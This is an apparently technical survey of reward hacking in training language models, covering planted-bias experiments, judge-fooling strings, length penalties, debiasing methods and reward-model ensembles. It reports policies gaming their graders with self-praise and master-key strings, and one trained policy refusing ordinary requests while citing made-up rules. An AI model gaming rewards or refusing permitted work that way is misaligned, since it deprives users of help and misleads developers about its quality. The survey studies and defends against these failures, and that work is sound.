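A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes CHERRL, a test environment in which the researchers plant one bias at a time:

training reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

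Qwen3.5-27B scores answers against the rubric and checks them for the feature. The ordinary score serves as the gold reward, although it comes from an LLM judge that has its own biases. The researchers tested four planted biases by training Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

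| Rewarded feature | Hacking began on VerInstruct | Hacking began on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Never | Step 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A certain format | Step 301 | Never |

The researchers suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because it rarely produced those features for those kinds of prompt. In the other six runs, hacking tended to start earlier if the feature was associated with good answers from the start. They measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. The ratio was above 1 for words expressing certainty on VerInstruct and for blessings on HealthBench, but only 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise. A feature that appears in good answers spreads along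 with them at first, before the policy depends on the bonus. Six runs are few, but Egashira and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where a phrase's association with correct answers helped determine whether it took over.

After hacking began, the feature became at least 40 points more common within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the format was probably harder to learn.

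Hacking that started late was no less harmful. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below both its score before training (42.8) and the score of a policy trained without a planted bias (47.4). Other benchmarks that use LLM judges may not show such damage. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the one trained without a bias.

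The researchers also built an agent to find the start of hacking from a run's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, without knowing which bias they had planted. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it appeared. The better of two versions identified hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six, but with an average error of 45 to 70 steps when it used Anthropic's models. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Because the agent compares early answers with late ones, it is better suited to diagnosing a run than to giving early warning.

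### Policies that fool the gold judge

All of this relies on a more trusted judge to detect when the training reward has gone wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy can also learn to fool that judge without training on its scores.

They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores and used them as training judges. When a judge gave its score immediately, the policy's training reward approached the maximum while its gold score eventually fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. A larger judge only delayed the decline. Other judges learned to write reasoning like the gold judge's before giving a score. Policies trained with these judges did well on both measures, and their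 gold scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read 100 answers from the most successful policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. It refused ordinary requests, cited rules it had made up, and added text praising its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour.

The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge that compares models' answers with a fixed baseline's on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, came within a point of o3 on difficult prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower, so the result depends partly on the starting policy.

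How well a training judge agreed with the gold judge did not predict the outcome. In this table, 100 would mean perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning not copied from the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
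| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Rubrics improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but did not prevent reward hacking. The gold score stayed high only when the training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the training judge also copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so answers that fooled one were likely to fool the other. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly.

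A stronger model is therefore a safe gold judge only if its mistakes differ from the training judge's. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two were closely related by design, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B. A judge from another developer might have revealed the problem, and reading a few answers would have exposed it at once. Using a gold judge related to the training judge is not unusual. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to work with long documents, reports frequent hacking of its training judge, Qwen3-14B. It screens answers for signs of hacking before grading them, and uses a larger Qwen3 model for the final evaluation so that exploits of the smaller one don't inflate the results. That should catch errors that only the smaller model makes, but perhaps not those that the two share.

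### Does dropping criteria at random help?

Rubric dropout is meant to reduce the reward from shortcuts without changing the judge. At each training step, the software ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria, often 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the full rubric in a single call, so dropout adds no judging work.

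Dropping criteria at random is meant to make a reward less reliable when it depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of its group because of one 4-point criterion, and another is 4 points ahead because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The explanation is less convincing for a shortcut that works on every prompt, such as a standard layout. Different prompts lose different criteria, so the shortcut is still rewarded on about half the prompts in every batch, and much of the noise averages out.

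They trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a gold score on separate benchmarks: the hard subset of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after reward hacking had begun.

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
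|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Almost every figure comes from a single run. The only setting run twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between runs is larger than every gain in medicine and two of the six in science. Still, the runs with 30% dropout beat the baseline in all six settings, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if dropout had no effect. The evidence supports some benefit from dropout, most clearly in science, but not a precise estimate of its size.

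Dropout also did little to raise the best score a policy reached. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.5 in medicine and 69.8 in science, compared with 31.2 and 67.5 without it. By step 600, the science score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, rather than 21.5. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better policy than continuing to train with it, so dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

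A variant called block dropout removes criteria with similar wording together, because dropping one of three near-identical criteria leaves two that reward the same thing. At a 50% rate, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while block dropout removes them half the time. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout beat independent dropout in all six settings, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the medical setting they ran twice, where they compared only the later run of each method. Averaging both runs reduces that gain to about 0.9 points.

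Neither version can make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Dropping criteria at random leaves their relative weights the same on average, so a policy still loses no reward for a false statement that no criterion checks.

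## Removing biases and training judges on their own mistakes

Rubric dropout leaves the judge's errors in place. Other methods try to remove them, either by correcting a reward model's scores for a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, or by retraining a reward model or judge on answers that fool it. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies in the RLVR literature that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

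### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction for a bias towards long answers takes away a fixed amount for every token:

corrected reward = r − α × (number of tokens)

In the earlier example with two features, every extra hundred words added 0.85 points, so a penalty of 0.85 per hundred words would cancel the bias. With a real reward model, nobody knows the right penalty, α, in advance. Singhal and colleagues (2023) based α on the standard deviation of the rewards. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) objected that the right value also depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes with the policy. They tuned α by hand, and the penalty improved the answers at a given length.

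A penalty can also push the policy from one bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for 600 GRPO steps on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a penalty. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions with free-form answers) | 56% | 41% |
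| Average confidence the policy stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. With half the penalty, the changes in confidence were close to the smallest that four runs could detect.

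Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the length penalty discourages hedging. Phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores, so dropping them raises a policy's reward in two ways. They did not test this directly, and the explanation accounts for the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. But they cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues with a similar outcome, in which three other policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, by refusing too many requests.

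In the training runs, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to the user. It might have strengthened this bias too, because responses that side with the user can be shorter. Among 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

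### Fitting the correction to the reward model

Post-hoc reward calibration, published in 2025, replaces the fixed penalty with a smooth curve. It fits the curve to the scores and lengths of a collection of answers, then subtracts from each answer's score the curve's value at that answer's length.

Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and had each one pick the best of 64 answers. Across all answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

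The two figures can move in opposite directions because the first one combines answers to different prompts. A question that calls for an essay gets longer answers than one that calls for a date. If the essays also tend to score higher, the curve removes that difference in score. But best-of-n sampling and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so the difference never affected them.

Fein and colleagues avoid this problem in their method of editing a reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for long answers and for short answers to the same prompts, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new answer, the edited activation is

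h′ = h − (h · v)v

This removes the part of h that points along v before the reward model computes its score. The table compares the two methods. A win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model picked better answers than the uncorrected one, according to a comparison that adjusts for length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate: curve | AlpacaEval win rate: edited activations | GSM8K accuracy: uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy: curve | GSM8K accuracy: edited activations |
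|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Only DeBERTa, the one model with the classic preference for longer answers, improved much. On mathematics, neither method helped the newer models much, and the curve lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score by 3.6 points. The comparison may favour the edited activations, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers. They also used the curve at its default strength, although its developers had found that a stronger setting worked best on one benchmark.

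### Two scores instead of one

ODIN removes length while the reward model is learning. The model gives each answer two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and learns people's preferences from their sum:

loss = −log σ[(r_Q + r_L) of the chosen answer − (r_Q + r_L) of the rejected one]

A second term in the loss separates the two scores:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L is perfectly correlated with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. The length score r_L can then account for people's preference for long answers, so the quality score r_Q doesn't have to. After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

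In Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, policies trained with ODIN scored higher at a given length than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even one with a tuned length penalty. This held for two training algorithms. Other language models did most of the grading. But ODIN also computes its correlation across different prompts, so it may share some of the curve's weakness.

Later work suggests that length bias is hard to remove completely. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several reward models designed to ignore length. Its own method had the lowest correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, but the correlation was still 0.468. The paper also reports that reducing the bias did not harm the reasoning or knowledge of policies trained on these reward models.

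Removing all of the length bias can also be a mistake. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy on a model's scores with different amounts of length correction. Responses became 35% shorter with no correction, but with the full correction they became 34% longer and ran into the length limit. The paper recommends measuring how much the correction varies within a group of answers and dividing that by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. A large ratio means the correction can outweigh correctness in determining which answers training reinforces.

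All of these methods need someone to identify the bias first. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes this criticism of ODIN and similar methods, most of which handle one bias each. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) handles five, including bold text and exclamation marks, by adjusting the neurons linked to each. It is unclear whether it helps with others.

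### Why a benchmark can't confirm that a correction worked

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or went too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward model and correction give identical test results but different outcomes after training. The outcome depends on the answers each policy can write, which the test set might not contain.

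Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but in training with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty. A correction that stretches the scores can therefore weaken the penalty without changing a benchmark result. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels this effect.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 studies of methods for correcting biases in preference training. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 found that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not properly check whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n sampling or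 a short training run on at least two policies, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user each time.

### Capping the reward

A developer who can't identify the bias can limit how much any answer earns. Reward clipping replaces every score above c with c and every score below −c with −c:

clipped reward = min(max(r, −c), c)

With c = 2, scores of 1, 1.5, 3 and 9 become 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. If the 9 came from an exploit, that answer no longer scores higher than the honest answer that got a 3, but it still scores higher than the one that got a 1.5. The policy can therefore keep learning the exploit until its answers reach the cap.

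Chen and colleagues found that only some values of c improved the results. A cap as low as 1 held back learning, because it also removed the differences between good answers and very good ones. Clipping can't help with a judge that outputs YES or NO, because its rewards are already limited to 0 and 1, and a master key gets the same 1 as a correct solution.

### Adding training pairs that make style useless

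Another approach changes the reward model's training data so that style no longer predicts which answer people chose. RRM, a 2024 method, does this by adding comparisons that include answers written for other prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a more targeted version called Crome, which adds two kinds of comparison.

For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

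For the second kind, Crome puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in length, layout or tone shouldn't earn points. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they are 3 points apart. Before training, Crome discards the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges confidently and correctly.

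The table gives average accuracy on the original RewardBench for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety and reasoning questions. On the harder chat questions, RRM did better than Crome with the two larger base models.

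Crome doesn't need to be told which biases to remove, so it might work for ones its developers never thought of. They tested this by changing answers in ways that kept their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. But it still lost about 20% of its original accuracy, compared with 22% for RRM, so much of its advantage on the changed answers came from being more accurate before the changes.

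Srivastava and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers. With 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better on 45% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's better on 22%, with ties on the rest. The result against RRM was almost the same. Picking from 32 answers is a mild form of optimization, since the policy doesn't learn from the scores and so can't learn to produce more of what Crome overrates.

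### A reward model that finds its own errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to write the examples that it will get wrong. To find false positives, their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. It trains a policy on the preference data with the labels swapped, so that this policy writes bad answers.
2. At each step of a new answer, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of r + α × log π. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer so far and π is the token's probability. The second part keeps the text readable.
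3. It keeps the finished answer if the reward model scores it above the good answer from the original pair.
4. It adds the good answer and the new bad one to the training data as a corrected pair, and trains the reward model again from scratch.

To find false negatives, REFORM starts from a policy that writes good answers and picks the tokens that lower the score. It does all this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently. The training set grows by about 10%, whereas RRM makes it eight times as large.

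Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets of preferences about harmful and harmless answers. They padded test answers with extra words, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled them, or put harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary ones or RRM's, although capitals reduced it slightly more. REFORM's models had not trained specifically on any of the four changes, so they learned something more general than a list of patterns.

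On unchanged answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each collection had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 more errors, too few to show a real loss.

REFORM's search was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. But random changes and prompted rewrites were about as good as REFORM at finding bad answers with high scores. Its main advantage is therefore in finding false negatives, not the false positives that lead to reward hacking.

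They also trained policies with the new reward models. The answers stayed as readable as before and became slightly less harmful, according to Gemini. But the researchers stopped the main reinforcement-learning runs early, so the results don't show whether REFORM prevents the late decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In mathematics, comparing each new example with the reference answer could confirm that it is wrong, but the experiments covered only safety.

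### Master-RM: teaching a judge to reject opening sentences

Zhao and colleagues started with the training data for Multi-sub RM, a fine-tuned judge that already rejected most master keys. The dataset has 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a policy's response and a verdict. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of the master keys but is fairly reliable on ordinary answers.

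They drew 20,000 of these examples at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve the questions step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task, and labelled it NO. They checked that none of these sentences matched the ten master keys, so that the keys could serve as a test. Then they created Master-RM-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples to give the right verdict.

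| Judge | Average FPR on master keys | Highest FPR for one key on one dataset | Agreement with people (Cohen's κ) | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

The original 160,000 examples account for most of the improvement. On the three mathematics datasets, Multi-sub RM already accepted no key more than 0.3% of the time. The extra sentences mainly helped on NaturalReasoning, where the average FPR fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The benefit extended beyond sentences, since the judge's FPR for a blank space on that dataset also fell, from 11.5% to 0.1%. A larger version with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse, with an average of 0.8%.

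Adding 20,000 rejections probably didn't make the judge reject many more correct answers. Its agreement with people, measured on 500 answers, barely changed, and its accuracy on the harder benchmark rose. Both measures combine false positives and false negatives, so they can't rule out a small increase in false negatives. Unlike removing the question from the prompt, adding rejections can also work for subjects where the judge needs the question.

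Li and colleagues later tested both judges with strings they had found using other models. On MATH, at least one string fooled Multi-sub RM on 10.8% of problems and Master-RM on 9.6%. On the other three datasets, the two judges' rates were within half a percentage point of each other. The 20,000 sentences therefore gave almost no extra protection against strings of a different kind. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing it, neither judge accepted any of the solutions.

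Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses. They did not report repeating their collapsed training run with Master-RM as the judge, so it is unclear whether a policy would have learned other responses that Master-RM wrongly accepts.

### Hardening a judge and then training on it

Li and colleagues tested their hardened judge as a reward. To find strings that fool a judge, they gave a language model a question and a cue for the last step of a solution, then collected likely continuations of up to seven tokens. They kept those that changed the judge's verdict from NO to YES. Because a language model assigns these strings high probability, a policy could plausibly write them too.

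They then fine-tuned the judge, Qwen3-30B, on 10,000 examples. Half were labelled YES and contained the reference answer after some messy opening text. The other half were labelled NO and contained the strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, or strings inside a plausible solution. The share of problems on which the judge accepted at least one string found with other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers, but these had the same form as its training examples, so the test doesn't show how it treats real solutions.

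Next, they repeated their ten training runs per dataset with the hardened judge and the same small policy. As before, a run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000.

| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
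| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of rewards that went to correct answers | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Share of responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

A few very bad runs inflate the averages, but the medians also fell by a factor of four or five. Accepted empty responses, the most common exploit, fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets. Li and colleagues report that their strings did not cover that exploit, so the hardening extended beyond the patterns in the training data. The higher accuracy suggests that the judge had not become too strict for the policy to learn.

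Even with the hardened judge, responses shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs, compared with five runs with the original judge. The count of false positives may be too low, because a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text, even if the solution is wrong and only happens to contain the right number.

To see what the hardening had missed, Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. For 10.25% of problems, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. The rate was 19% for problems from GSM8K. Across the four hardened judges they tested, the overall rate ranged from 8.75% to 31%. Part of the increase from 0.4% may come from using so many more strings. A search aimed at the hardened Qwen3-30B itself produced 807 candidates, none of which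 fooled it.

The choice of strings can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues sorted the strings for another judge, Omni-Judge, into nine types, such as imitations of chat formatting, and fine-tuned the judge on different selections. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one unseen string worked.

| Strings used for hardening | Problems on which an unseen string worked | Correct answers accepted |
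|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5, each of a different type | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 100% |
| 10 that had worked most often | 98.2% | 100% |
| 50, mostly of two types | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each type | 10.0% | 100% |

Training on the ten most successful strings made the judge far easier to fool with other strings than it had been without any hardening. A developer who tested it only on those ten strings would have missed this, because its score on them was nearly perfect. The version trained on five strings was the hardest to fool, but it rejected one correct answer in six. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact figures could vary.

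Li and colleagues could not confirm that balancing the types helps during reinforcement learning. Their small policy never found the strings that fool Omni-Judge, so training did not collapse even with the original version.

A stronger policy might also find errors that the small one couldn't, but Li and colleagues tried their 7-billion-parameter policy only with the original judge. Blocking one exploit can lead a policy to another, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. No second pattern took over in Li and colleagues' runs with the hardened Qwen3-30B, but those runs lasted only 500 steps.

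## Ensembles and panels of judges

A developer can use several judges instead of making one more robust, so that an answer one judge wrongly accepts gets little reward if the others reject it. This protects a training run only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose that k reward models give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_k. Three common rules turn these into one reward R:

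- the mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- the minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement: R = mean − λ × variance

For example, three reward models each give an honest answer 2 points, but give an exploit 1, 1 and 7. The mean favours the exploit by 3 to 2, because one model overrates it. The minimum favours the honest answer by 2 to 1. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also favours the honest answer, by 2 to −1, because the exploit's scores have a variance of 8.

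The minimum and the variance of the scores are meaningful only if the reward models use the same scale, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A reward model that adds 5 points to every answer to a prompt has the same Bradley-Terry loss as one that doesn't, because the gaps between scores stay the same. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss, which pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

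The usual rules for combining judges' YES or NO outputs are majority vote and unanimity, which accepts an answer only if every judge does.

### Three judges with and without a shared blind spot

If three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts a wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Requiring a unanimous vote reduces this to 0.1³, or 0.1%.

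| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of rewards undeserved if the policy is right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 90% | 68% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 97.2% | 35% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 3% |

The majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Unanimity nearly eliminates false positives but rejects more than a quarter of correct answers.

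The results change if all three judges always accept one pattern, such as a lone colon, that makes up 5% of the policy's wrong answers. Each judge can still have an FPR of 10% if it makes fewer errors on other answers. If those other errors are independent, the FPR is 5.8% for a majority vote and 5.0% for unanimity. The unanimity rate is fifty times what it would be if all errors were independent, but testing each judge separately would still show an FPR of 10%.

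Those are the rates before training. Every colon answer earns a reward under either rule, while most other wrong answers earn nothing, so training favours the colon. If colons become half of the policy's wrong answers, the FPR reaches 50% under both rules. The panel still blocks patterns that fool only one judge, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. Repeated votes from a single judge don't block these patterns, because every vote has the same weaknesses.

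### Early tests of reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was the gold measure and labelled the training pairs. The ensemble members had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

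The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty. The mean also worked with clean labels, but with flipped labels the gold score eventually declined. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels.

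In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no reduction in the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited learning considerably. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and the gains from ensembling added to those from larger reward models.

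Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble members disagreed. When they trained a policy on the members' mean score, the variance between members grew to 2.5 to 3 times its starting value, as the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated. With flipped labels and a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

These results may overstate how well ensembles work, because the labels came from a model and the added errors were random. Human labellers' mistakes tend to follow a pattern, such as approving longer answers, and every member of the ensemble would learn the same pattern.

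### Why reward models from the same pretraining share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

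On answers like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They differed on the answers that optimization selected. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining also rated that answer highly, while models with different pretraining rated it clearly lower. This gap did not disappear in the larger models.

Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to misjudge an unfamiliar answer in the same direction, probably because they start with the same features. Preference data determines how to score familiar answers but is consistent with many ways of scoring unfamiliar ones, so a reward model scores those using features it learned in pretraining.

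Ensembles worked better when their reward models had different pretraining. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, single reward models of the largest size chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that averaged their members' scores reached 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger reward model fell most often when the policy was trained on a single reward model, and least often when it was trained on an ensemble with different pretraining. PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the same preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had.

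Even the differently pretrained ensembles failed to stop several exploits:

- Answers from a general assistant turned into lists about half the time, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

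The two-feature example from earlier shows why such exploits survive. If three reward models learn from the same data and give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 points for every extra hundred words, the mean rises by 0.85 points per hundred words and the minimum by 0.80. Even with a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the models disagree so little that the combined reward would keep rising until the answer was about 51,000 words longer.

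Reward models can share errors caused by their pretraining or their preference data. Changing the pretraining does not remove the errors caused by the preference data.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models themselves. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the weights of M fine-tuned reward models, WARM uses a single reward model with the weights

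φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of the M models works because they all start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that a mixture of two is at least as accurate as the average of their separate accuracies. Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network with useless outputs. The models differ because they were trained with different data orders, learning rates and other settings, and began from different points in earlier training.

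Policies trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with one reward model. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights also reduces the effect of memorized wrong labels, which averaging scores can't do. Each member memorizes wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights weakens what the members don't have in common.

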